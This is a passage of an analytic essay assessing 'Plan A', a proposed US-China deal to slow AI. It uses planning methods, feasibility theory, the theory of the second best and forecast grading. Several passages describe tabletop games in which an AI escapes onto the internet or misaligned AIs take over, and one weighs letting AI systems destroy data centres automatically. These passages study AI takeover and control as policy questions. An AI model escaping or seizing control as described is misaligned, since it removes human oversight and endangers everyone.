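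1. Find the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly were it false. Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term "load-bearing". Organisations rarely write all of these down, so analysts have to dig for them in documents and interviews. In Plan A, one is that both governments will go on wanting the deal until researchers have solved alignment.
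2. Work out which of them are vulnerable. The planners decide how far ahead they are looking, then search for plausible events in that period that would break the assumption. These don't have to be likely. Before 2040, a new president might conclude that AI isn't dangerous after all, or a recession might turn voters against limits on growth.
3. Set signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less safe. One might be a leading presidential candidate who promises to withdraw.
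4. Choose shaping actions, which try to control whether the assumption holds. Governments could start paying the citizen's dividend early, so that voters have something to lose if the deal ends.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for the assumption to fail anyway. The planners invent a plausible world in which it has already failed, and ask what they would wish they had done. Here they might wish that the world had built fewer chips.

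Planners can take the last three steps in any order once they have finished the first two. Shaping and hedging are easy to confuse because both are actions to take now. A family is shaping when it repairs its roof before winter and hedging when it buys insurance.

Good signposts are scarce. Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost has to be unambiguous, and that an opponent may try to mislead whoever is watching it. A postponed inspection could be a sign of bad faith or just the result of bad weather, and a leader can publicly praise a treaty while preparing to leave it. Acts that commit resources, such as a vote to fund withdrawal, are usually better evidence than speeches, but they also tend to come later.

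In this example the shaping action works against the hedging action. Large dividends require a booming AI economy, which needs chips. Larger dividends therefore give people more reason to keep the deal, but also make the world more dangerous if they break it.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson's objection to Plan A is about this conflict. He imagines a city that stops a fire at its gates, then fills its streets with wooden structures meant for studying the fire and guiding it safely through. If the fire got in, it would spread much faster than it would have without them.

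The fire in this analogy is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each advance speeds up the next. Plan A holds software back from about 2030, while the world's compute grows roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Kokotajlo guesses that the speedup for AI research is closer to three times. The table starts with an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 and shows how long it would take if the deal collapsed later.

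| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | At the estimate Davidson uses | At Kokotajlo's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | about 15 days | about 5 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 14 hours | under 4 days |

The times for 2040 are probably too short, because some experiments take a week no matter how many chips a company owns, and researchers can't plan the next one until they see the result. But even if every figure in the table were too short by a factor of ten, a collapse in 2040 would still leave governments between about six days and five weeks.

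Davidson adds that algorithms, as well as chips, could fuel rapid AI development if a government left the deal. The algorithms that the Consortium had judged too dangerous to use would be public, so that government could start using them immediately. By the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would also have enough compute to begin rapid AI development themselves.

The plan includes mutually assured compute destruction to address this problem, which Davidson had raised on a draft. If it worked, a race that would have taken days should take about a year again, leaving time to negotiate another deal.

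Davidson accepts the logic but doubts that a government would act on it. In the nuclear version, America doesn't attack Russia because Russia would hit back. By the same reasoning, China would leave America's data centres alone because America would destroy China's in return. Plan A needs China to attack anyway, accepting a certain and enormous loss to stop a danger that its leaders might still be arguing about.

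The exchange would also leave China weaker. Just before a collapse in 2040, America would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. Both countries would also keep a reserve that matches what they had before the deal, with 80% of it held by America and 8% by China. China would go from having more than half as much compute as America to having a tenth as much. Davidson therefore thinks China would act only if its leaders were firmly convinced that a fast intelligence explosion could end in an AI takeover. That conviction would have to last for years, through changes of leadership in both countries.

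Carrying out the threat in Plan A would destroy most of the physical economy, because the plan leaves chip factories and robots vulnerable as well as data centres. Otherwise, a country could soon use its surviving chip factories to replace what it had lost, or its surviving robots to rebuild the factories. Davidson points out that Nvidia talked the American government out of export controls on its chips, with far less at stake.

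He suggests that one possible fix is to take the decision away from people as the stock of compute grows, and let highly reliable AI systems destroy data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also make a false alarm much worse. 1a3orn had already objected that an AI emergency gives no signal as clear as a missile launch. Even missile warnings can be wrong. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that the report was mistaken, and an automatic system would have had no person to make that judgment.

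Davidson leans towards a different hedge: stop building chips and factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. A collapse would then be less dangerous because there would be fewer chips and factories to fuel it. He admits that progress through bigger models is probably safer, because such models can go on reasoning in words that people can read, and that software secrets spread more easily than data centres do.

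Readers who commented on the essay in Forethought's newsletter were divided. One thought that good enough verification of compute would solve most of the problems Davidson raised, and asked whether the deal should slow chip production as well. The same reader thought relying on software progress would be worse, because somebody might stumble on a far more efficient kind of AI, and because governments can count chips but would have to argue about which research is acceptable. A plan that relied on software progress would therefore need the missing procedures, since it would face a dispute like the one over continual learning every few months.

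Verification could help detect a violation sooner, which matters a lot if the whole race takes two weeks. But it can't ensure the will to respond, which is Davidson's main worry. He is still sympathetic to Plan A overall, and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination. But Plan A gives the deal only about an even chance of reaching 2040 in good condition. The main plan should therefore cover what happens after a collapse, and the choice between limiting chips and threatening to destroy them deserves as much work as the inspections have had.

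### Three hundred games and one refloated fleet

The evidence that these methods improve plans is weaker than their use by armies might suggest. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. Watching one plan for years wouldn't prove it either, unless somebody ran a rival plan in parallel. They instead judged the method by whether planners found it useful, and reported that army planners did.

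The most famous case for wargaming is War Plan Orange, the American navy's plan for a war with Japan, which officers revised for more than thirty years before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Between the two world wars, the Naval War College ran more than 300 games, well over a hundred of them about a war with Japan. Players moved model ships across a floor marked in squares, and umpires used tables to work out the damage.

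The games seem to have changed the plan. Early versions had the fleet rush across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. In game after game, the fleet arrived worn down, with no base nearby for repairs. By the mid-1930s the planners had mostly abandoned the rush and planned instead to take islands one after another and build bases on them, which is broadly how America fought the war. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet and had studied at the college, later wrote that nothing in the war had surprised him except the kamikaze attacks.

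Nimitz's tribute is generous, since he wrote it after winning and Pearl Harbor had surprised nearly everyone. The players had also treated submarines mostly as scouts for the battle fleet, but in the war American submarines sank more than half of the merchant ships Japan lost. No comparable navy did without the games, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to the plan's success. They were probably most useful for showing hundreds of officers the same practical difficulty until the officers stopped hoping it would go away.

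Millennium Challenge 2002 is the standard cautionary example. This American exercise cost about $250 million, involved about 13,500 people and simulated a war against a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the opposing "red" force, struck first with missiles and small boats. In the simulation, his attack sank sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier.

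The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They had reason to, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other things and would have learned little from an exercise that ended in its opening days. But the organisers also began telling red which weapons it could use and where to put them. Van Riper stepped aside in protest, and blue won. The command that ran the exercise later conceded in its report that its restrictions on red had effectively scripted the ending.

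Blue's early defeat didn't prove that a real fleet would have sunk, because a simulation can favour either side, and its later victory was even weaker evidence. A scenario's writer, like those organisers, decides what red does next. Having an outsider with experience of Chinese politics play Xi in the 2031 dispute, free to refuse, would test Plan A better than writing another draft of the chapter.

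### Imagining that the plan has already failed

A premortem is much cheaper than a wargame. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it as a meeting held before a project starts. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone works alone to write down reasons for the failure, then they take turns reading them out, starting with the project manager. In one of Klein's examples, a team was building software to help plan air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that it wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

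In the best-known premortem experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and divided them among five conditions. Students in the premortem group, who imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. *The premortem*, an online chapter on the research, summarises the experiment.

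Lower confidence is only an improvement if people were too confident before. Nobody carried out the lockdown, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the students who did the premortem judged the plan more accurately or just more pessimistically. Writers also tend to exaggerate an earlier result by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. Klein described this as a 30% better ability to identify reasons correctly, but the study didn't measure whether the reasons were good.

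Two later studies examined quality. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), also covered in *The premortem*, gave teams of four to six people, drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. The case was historical, so the researchers knew which risks the original planners had missed. A panel judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and were more likely to find those the original planners had missed.

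In *Improving Planning*, a thesis on premortems, 52 army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises, using a premortem for half the exercises and a standard military review for the other half. After a premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. This is the most direct evidence that premortems improve what people do as well as what they predict, though a field exercise is very different from a treaty. But there are few controlled, randomised experiments on ways of evaluating plans, according to Veinott (2020).

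A premortem on Plan A could take a single afternoon. Participants would imagine that it is 2035 and the deal has collapsed, then write down why. Gandhi (2021) studied 2,345 people who were predicting sports results or pursuing their own goals, and found that premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame causes outside their control. American participants would probably blame most failures on Chinese cheating. The leader could counter this by allowing only failures that began in Washington, then holding the same meeting with Chinese participants and allowing only those that began in Beijing.

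## Whether a low chance of adoption counts against a plan

A premortem on Plan A starts by supposing that governments adopted it, though its authors think they probably won't. According to 80,000 Hours, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, which some readers consider low enough to dismiss the plan. One critic whom Mowshowitz quotes calls it "pure fantasy". Another reader thought an honest forecast would be too low to be worth discussing, and would rather persuade the biggest companies and governments, one at a time, to take smaller steps.

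On launch day, Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend "what would actually be good" to an audience that probably won't listen. He described a slightly stricter rule to 80,000 Hours, saying that his team left out anything governments couldn't conceivably do, such as obeying the AI Futures Project forever, and mostly chose the best remaining measures rather than those most likely to be adopted. Whether that rule is sensible depends on what the low chance of adoption measures and on what happens if governments follow only part of the advice.

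### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a plan has six independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success. The chance that all six succeed is about 5%. Another plan, also with six independent steps, has only a 25% chance of success at its first step and an 80% chance at each of the other five. Its overall chance is about 8%, so it is more likely to succeed, even though its first step makes it look less realistic.

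The second plan also usually wastes less work when it fails, because it tends to fail at the start. It has only about a 17% chance of getting through the first step and then failing at a later one, perhaps after years of work, compared with about 55% for the first plan. Plan A is closer to the second plan, since the deal is unlikely but the authors think the odds after it are much better.

Real steps are rarely independent, because one event can make all of them easier. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a frightening AI accident, and each of the six steps has a 90% chance of succeeding if the accident happens and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance that all six succeed is now about 22%, more than four times the earlier answer.

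Each later step should therefore be judged by how likely it is once the earlier steps have happened. In January 2020 hardly anyone would have expected Donald Trump to sign a law adding $600 a week to unemployment benefits, but he signed it in March. Mowshowitz says he didn't foresee this either, but argues that something like it was likely once lockdowns were going to last for months. Similarly, it is hard to imagine the US government admitting Chinese inspectors today, but the president in Plan A has just won an election that was mostly about AI. Kokotajlo says people in Washington are good at judging what is politically feasible now and bad at judging what will be feasible after AI has changed things, though he doubts that anybody really knows.

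A plan's steps can also work against each other. Mowshowitz agrees with a critic that Plan A needs alignment to be hard enough to justify the plan, yet easy enough to solve before the deal breaks down. Evidence that alignment is very hard would make governments more willing to sign, but it would also make ten years less likely to be enough to solve it.

Multiplying many pessimistic guesses produces the opposite error. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. Trump won, though one surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong. But surviving the early stages would show that the usual obstacles didn't stop him, so his chances at the later ones should have been well above 50%.

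A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing its steps more finely. Three steps at 60% each have about a 22% chance of all succeeding. If the critic splits each step of the same plan in two and gives every half 60%, the total falls to about 5%. Each half should get about 77%, so that the two together still come to 60%. A list of steps also tends to leave out other routes to the same result. One way to catch these mistakes is to also estimate the chance of the whole plan directly and, if the two estimates are far apart, look for the reason.

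### The chance of adoption and the chance of success

A plan with a 50% chance of adoption and a 10% chance of working if adopted has a 5% chance of success overall. A plan with the two numbers swapped has the same overall chance, but the first plan mainly needs more research, while the second needs more people to argue for it.

The total is also of little use to an advocate deciding how to spend a year. That decision depends on how much a year's work would raise a plan's chance of adoption, and how much better the world would be if the plan were adopted. By Lifland's estimates, Plan A improves the chance of avoiding an AI takeover by 47 percentage points over Plan D, the unrestrained race, and Plan C improves it by 15. If either would replace Plan D, raising Plan A's chance of adoption by one point is worth about as much as raising Plan C's by three. An advocate who could raise Plan C's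 chance by five points with the effort needed to raise Plan A's by one should work on Plan C, even if they think Plan A is the better plan.

The AI Futures Project has some weak evidence about how Plan A would go if governments adopted it. It has run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. In about ten of them, the organisers assumed that America and China had already agreed informally to something like Plan A. Kokotajlo says these games went much better on average, though a few still went horribly wrong. Because the games started with an agreement in place, they provide no evidence about how likely governments are to adopt the plan.

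The other games offer a little evidence about adoption. In about four in a hundred, the players shut down AI development by international agreement because an AI had escaped, and began planning to rebuild it slowly and openly, much as in Plan A. The AI was still loose on the internet when the game ended. This suggests that players are most likely to choose something like Plan A when it may already be too late. The rate isn't a forecast, though, since the players weren't presidents and the group designed the games.

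Philosophers also separate what people could do from what they are likely to do. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Political Feasibility*, propose two tests of feasibility, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in *Feasibility Four Ways*. An action fails the first test if it is incompatible with a hard constraint, one that nobody can ever breach, such as a law of physics. Under the second test, one outcome is more feasible than another if the people concerned would be more likely to achieve it by trying, given soft constraints such as a shortage of money. The second test assumes that people try because lack of motivation shouldn't make an action infeasible. For example, a man who never phones his mother can't excuse himself by saying that phoning her is infeasible.

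On this account, the chance that nobody tries Plan A doesn't make it less feasible, but how feasible it is depends on who has to try. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an American president tries to carry out the plan, a 40% chance that Beijing agrees if asked, and a 70% chance that the plan works if both governments try. The plan then has about a 6% chance of working overall. That chance is 28% if we judge the plan as advice to the president and assume the president tries, and 70% if we judge it as advice to both governments and assume both try.

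Hamlin thinks the idea of trying needs much more examination, and mentions that the philosopher David Wiens has criticised how Gilabert and Lawford-Smith treat motivation. Some obstacles work by stopping people from trying. A senator who knows that her party would drop her for supporting Chinese inspections may never propose them, and her party's hostility seems relevant to whether they are feasible. It seems better to count reluctance heavily against a recommendation only when no argument could overcome it.

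Hamlin also points out that actions which are feasible separately may not be feasible together. A president might have enough support to restrict American companies or to make concessions to China, but not enough for both.

A goal that is out of reach today can still be useful. Hamlin gives the example of a disease that nobody can eradicate because there is no vaccine. Wanting to eradicate it is a reason to fund research on a vaccine. Similarly, Plan A can help engineers decide which monitoring devices to build, even if no government is ready to use them.

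### Professor Procrastinate

Sometimes a person could complete the best course of action but wouldn't finish it if they started. The standard example comes from a 1978 essay by the philosopher Holly Smith, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed the example in an influential 1986 paper.

A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the comments, but she would not write them if she agreed to.

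Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she could perform. Actualists, including Jackson and Pargetter, think she ought to decline, because the student would actually end up better off. Both answers are uncomfortable, because the student gets no job if she agrees, and the actualist view lets her own unreliability excuse her from helping.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter distinguish how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. The options to compare depend on the question. Suppose someone is asked to write comments, and she wouldn't write them if she agreed. She ought to agree and then write the comments, but if the question is only whether she ought to agree, the answer is no. A sensible adviser would tell her to write the comments, but to say no now if she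 isn't going to. Most normative scenarios give only the first half of this advice, recommending a plan without saying what to do if it won't be carried out.

A more recent paper, *Probabilism*, offers a third answer, which doesn't require a settled fact about what the professor will freely do later. Following that approach, she could weigh the outcomes by how likely she is to follow through. If a first-rate offer is worth 10, a second-rate offer 6 and no offer 0, she should agree only if she has more than a 60% chance of writing the comments.

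Possibilism fully supports Plan A only if humanity is a single agent. The plan describes the best that people could do, but possibilism is about the best series of acts that one agent can perform. The president who signs the deal in 2029 can't perform a successor's acts, or Xi Jinping's, so even a possibilist adviser would have to treat those leaders' likely behaviour as part of the circumstances. It is easy to assume that humanity is a single agent when reading about what "we" should do.

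The professor's choice is difficult only because agreeing and then failing is worse than declining. Kokotajlo doesn't think Plan A has this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that if the deal broke down, the world would be "at least not worse" off than if nobody had made it, because scientists would understand AI better and more people would be prepared for its effects. If he is right, actualists and possibilists should both tell the president to try. But his claim depends on governments destroying the computing capacity built since the deal, and Davidson doubts that they would. If they don't, a president who expects the deal to collapse has a reason to decline, as the professor does.

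### When governments adopt only part of the plan

Carrying out only part of a good plan can be worse than doing nothing. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster made a general version of this point in 1956, in their theory of the second best. They showed that if an economy can't meet one of the several conditions for its best possible state, meeting all the others is not necessarily the next best thing and can make matters worse.

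Suppose a single company makes all of a country's steel and pollutes a river. The ideal policy is to tax the pollution and break up the monopoly. If the government can't pass the tax, it may do better to leave the monopoly alone, because a monopolist makes less steel to keep prices high, and so pollutes less than competing companies would. The theory implies that a reformer has to examine each combination of reforms, not that partial reforms usually do harm.

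Greenblatt thinks Plan A does well here, as long as governments keep verification and strong transparency. He adds, in comments Mowshowitz reproduces, that badly done versions can "bootstrap into better ones".

The tabletop exercises give this some support. In one recent game, the players restricted how much compute companies could use for AI development but couldn't see what the companies did with it, so they kept tightening the limits. Few people could work with the AIs, and the AIs couldn't help with alignment research, so alignment made little progress. A couple of years later, a new administration removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in roughly two games. These games fit Greenblatt's view, because the players left out the part he considers essential, and also Lipsey and Lancaster's warning, because a slowdown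 without transparency gave people time they couldn't use well.

If governments made companies publish their algorithms but didn't slow the AI race, the least careful developers could use every discovery immediately. That could be worse than slowing the race without requiring publication.

Unfortunately, the part that Greenblatt relies on may be the hardest to get. When 80,000 Hours asked which aspect of the plan was least likely to happen, Kokotajlo thought it was probably total research transparency, ahead of a deal with China or a serious slowdown. His co-authors had not all thought it necessary, and some expected more ordinary auditing to be enough. Transparency is also easy to lose in a summary. Mowshowitz lists the five ideas he expects most people to take from Plan A:

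- AI development should slow down.
- America should make a deal with China.
- Governments should monitor the main sources of compute.
- Each side should be able to destroy the other's compute.
- Change will still feel very fast.

Publishing research isn't on the list. A president who learned about Plan A from a summary could easily try the version that failed in the game.

A failed attempt might still lead to something better. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a complete shutdown, doubts that Plan A would work as written. But he thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. This depends on leaders seeing the failure while they can still switch.

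Whether an ambitious plan is worth recommending can depend on the effect of a botched version. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of full adoption, which would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 40 percentage points, and a 30% chance of leading to a botched version, which would lower that chance by 10 points. Otherwise nothing happens. The expected gain is 4 points minus 3, or 1 point. A modest plan with a 50% chance of gaining 5 points has an expected gain of 2.5 points, so it is the better recommendation. If the botched version did no harm, the ambitious plan would have an expected gain of 4 points and would be the better recommendation.

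| Effect of the botched version | Expected gain from the ambitious plan | Better recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 10 points | 1 point | Modest plan |
| Costs 5 points | 2.5 points | Neither |
| No effect | 4 points | Ambitious plan |
| Gains 5 points | 5.5 points | Ambitious plan |

If Greenblatt is right, Plan A belongs in the last row. In this example, halving the chance of full adoption from 10% to 5% lowers the expected gain by 2 points, while moving from the last row to the first lowers it by 4.5 points. Critics of Plan A spend a lot of time on whether governments would adopt it, but they might learn more by asking what would happen if governments adopted it half-heartedly.

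An advocate may not have to choose between the two plans, because the modest one can be a first step towards the other. This is part of the case for starting with domestic regulation, which Kokotajlo now prefers. He points out that a breakthrough could come while America and China were still negotiating, so it is better to have some protection in place already. Rules that help even if the talks fail are a partial version of Plan A that does more good than harm. The main drawback he sees is that China might catch up slightly.

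### What publishing a plan does

Publishing a plan can change its chance of adoption. The economist Milton Friedman argued that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project released Plan A in this spirit.

Friedman's own proposals show how this can work. He argued for floating exchange rates in the early 1950s, when most governments fixed the value of their currencies. The big economies began to float theirs in 1973, after the fixed system broke down. He also wanted a negative income tax, which would pay money to people below a certain income. Congress never passed one, but in 1975 it created a similar, much smaller tax credit for low-paid workers. These examples are encouraging but selective, since most proposals are never adopted. Governments might also have floated their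 currencies in 1973 even if Friedman had never written about it.

His argument also changes what a low chance of adoption means. A 9% chance could mean that governments are never very interested. Or it could mean a 30% chance of a crisis, a 30% chance of adoption if the crisis comes, and almost no chance otherwise. In the second case, the plan would be worth having ready even though nearly everybody would reject it today. Mowshowitz argues that more and better planning for Covid in January and February 2020 would have been extremely valuable, although almost everyone was dismissing the premises as crazy.

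A published plan can be useful without a crisis. Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo gave him several reasons for releasing Plan A, and the one he remembers best is that it should serve as a floor. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal leads and whether that is at least as good as Plan A. Politicians may read Plan A too, since Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the group's AI 2027. After Plan A came out, a thousand AI company employees signed a petition saying that the government should be able to slow AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the petition encouraged him, but he didn't claim that Plan A had caused it.

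Publishing a plan can also do harm, and Ngo thinks Plan A may have done some. He objects to its treatment of relations between America and China as a race, which implies that whoever is ahead is winning. He expects AI to seriously disrupt politics in both countries well before superintelligence, which would make their leaders cautious. He argues that if influential writers keep treating a race as the default, they help bring one about and make trusting the other side look naive.

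Talk of a race could start one even if neither government wants it. Suppose each will go slowly only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do the same, and each currently puts that chance at 65%. If talk of a race lowers both estimates to 55%, both governments speed up, and each then sees the other doing what it feared. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. America continued a large build-up anyway, and the Soviet Union spent much of the decade catching up.

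Kokotajlo told Lawfare that "maybe he's right" about this. He said the group talks about a race because policymakers in Washington already do, and it wanted to start from their view and show them a way out. Mowshowitz also dislikes the race framing, but thinks most readers would have dismissed a scenario that ignored how little the two countries trust each other. He mentions another critic, who complains that Plan A doesn't take American hostility to China seriously enough.

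One more document about a race probably makes little difference in a city that already talks about one. This is only a partial defense, because Plan A is also meant to influence what governments do in a crisis, and if enough people read it for that to happen, its description of China will matter too. Domestic regulation would also help here. Ngo thinks a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of rules that each country had already adopted for its own reasons, and an advocate can argue for those rules without mentioning a race.

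## How to score a plan after the years it covers have passed

By 2040 everyone will know whether America and China made a deal about AI, but they may still disagree about whether Plan A was good advice, because the world can do badly by ignoring a good plan or do well without following one. Forecasts are easier to grade, and the AI Futures Project has already graded one of its own.

### AI 2027 at three-quarters speed

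In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo describe a four-step method. They wrote a detailed story of how they thought AI would develop, waited, and then checked whether events were roughly following the story and estimated how fast events were moving compared with it. The last step is to speed up or slow down the forecast to match that pace.

In February 2026, the graders estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the speed in AI 2027, counting only what they could measure. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and in its story AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so at this speed the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The graders expected growth in compute and staff to slow, and using their own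 model, they got later dates, between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends partly on how the graders averaged the results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which mostly grew on schedule, so a plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The graders thought this gave compute too much weight and averaged by category instead. Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best score was only 74.5%.

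In August the AI Futures Project repeated the exercise, got 70–90% depending on the method, and settled on 75%. AI progress may not have sped up by that much, because the graders had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The score for how much AI speeds up software research was much lower than most of the others. One of the graders explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the story.

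Three-quarters speed makes AI 2027 sound bolder than its authors' forecasts were, because the story used the year they thought most likely for AGI, and their medians were later. Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they finished the story, while the other authors' medians ran from 2031 to 2035. If AI keeps progressing at three-quarters of the story's speed, it will still be faster than most of the authors expected.

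### Why the grade doesn't cover politics

Speed is a useful grade only for something already moving in the predicted direction, such as revenue growing at 75% of the predicted pace. A government either signs a treaty or doesn't, so political predictions need a cruder method, such as counting hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades its own forecasts this way. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

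AI 2027's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", contains both kinds of prediction. It puts the best Chinese models about six months behind the American ones, and the August grading found a gap of about seven months. It also has the Communist Party merge China's AI projects and prioritize acquiring compute. The graders aren't experts on China, but they thought they would have heard if this had happened, and they called the section more of a miss.

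A trend such as revenue combines the decisions of thousands of engineers and millions of customers, so one person changing their mind hardly affects it. A decision by the Chinese leadership may depend on a few people, who may make it only once. Predicting trends well therefore shows some understanding of AI, but it isn't much evidence of understanding Xi Jinping. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known set of predictions from 2024, sensibly lists the two kinds of prediction separately. It has one line for whether AI can do a researcher's work by 2027 and another for whether the American government launches a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Both predictions are still open.

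### Four scores instead of one

A plan needs at least four scores, because it can do well on one and badly on another.

| Score | Question | When anyone can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Did events go as the authors said they would without the plan? | Only while people aren't following the plan |
| Conditional forecasts | When people took a step, did the predicted effect follow? | Only for the steps people took |
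| Adoption | How much of the plan did people carry out, and how likely did the authors think that was? | Always |
| Benefit | Did following the plan leave people better off than they would have been otherwise? | Never directly |

The first two scores conflict, because if governments adopt a plan, nobody sees what would have happened without it. In the late 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent about $300 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong, either because the repairs had worked or because the danger had been smaller than people thought.

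The best evidence came from countries that had prepared less. Italy and South Korea started late and spent relatively little, but they also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, although both countries also used software that others had already repaired. Plan A would leave less evidence, because if America and China slowed AI everywhere, there would be no unrestrained race in another country to compare with. The AI Futures Project's forecasts would no longer apply either, since it decided in August that they describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

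After a bad result, a plan's advocates can say that nobody followed it, which may well be true. If governments followed most of the plan, the advocates can blame the parts that were skipped. This excuse is easier to make when a plan has many requirements, just as advocates of a diet that forbids forty foods can blame any failure on a forbidden food the dieter ate.

To prevent this, authors can state beforehand how much of a plan must be carried out for it to count as followed. Greenblatt has more or less done so for Plan A by treating verification and strong transparency as essential. If governments did both and AI still escaped human control, he couldn't fairly blame the failure on the parts they left out.

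Energy plans are old enough to test these scores on. The AI Futures Project cites one of the three cases below, the International Energy Agency's net-zero roadmap, as a precedent on Plan A's front page.

### Lovins was right about the total

Amory Lovins's article "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1976, described two paths for American energy. The country then used about 75 quads a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units). On the "hard" path, it would build large coal and nuclear plants, and its energy use would more than double to about 160 quads in 2000. On the "soft" path, which Lovins recommended, greater efficiency would limit energy use to about 95 quads in 2000. Solar, wind and other mostly small-scale renewables would supply around a third of the total by then and nearly all of it by 2025.

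In 2000 America used about 99 quads of energy. Lovins's soft path was off by about 4%, and the hard path by more than 60%. His admirers often cite this result, which was impressive given that many official and industry forecasts at the time looked like the hard path.

The United States ended up with roughly the soft path's total energy use, but its energy supply was very different. Renewables provided about 6% of American energy in 2000, mostly from hydroelectric dams and burning wood. By 2024 they provided about 9%, and fossil fuels still provided more than four-fifths.

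If the hard path was meant as a baseline, showing what would happen unless America chose the other path, it was much too high. But even this is hard to judge, because America adopted some of the policies Lovins favoured, such as efficiency standards for appliances. These helped cut the energy America used for each dollar of output by about 40% between 1976 and 2000. Expensive oil and the decline of heavy industry also reduced it, and Congress had passed fuel economy standards for cars the year before his article came out. Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the 61-quad gap between the hard path and actual use was due to people taking his advice.

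Lovins also argued that the two paths were mutually exclusive, because money and institutions committed to one would get in the way of the other. That claim was tested between 1976 and 2000, when America's nuclear output roughly quadrupled and its coal use rose by about 80%. The country still became far more efficient. The big plants may have crowded out solar and wind, but they didn't prevent the efficiency gains, which were the half of the soft path that mattered most to total energy use.

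### The wedge that the world filled thirty years early

In 2004 Stephen Pacala and Robert Socolow published a plan in *Science* for keeping carbon emissions flat for fifty years. The world was emitting about 7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and they expected this to double by 2054, so keeping emissions flat would mean avoiding 7 billion tonnes a year by then. They divided this reduction into seven "wedges", each of which would grow steadily from zero to 1 billion tonnes a year. They listed 15 measures that could each provide a wedge, using technology already operating on an industrial scale.

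The baseline rises by 0.14 billion tonnes a year, reaching 9.8 billion in 2024. Actual emissions from fossil fuels and cement that year were about 10.3 billion tonnes, so the baseline looks like a good forecast of emissions if the plan wasn't followed.

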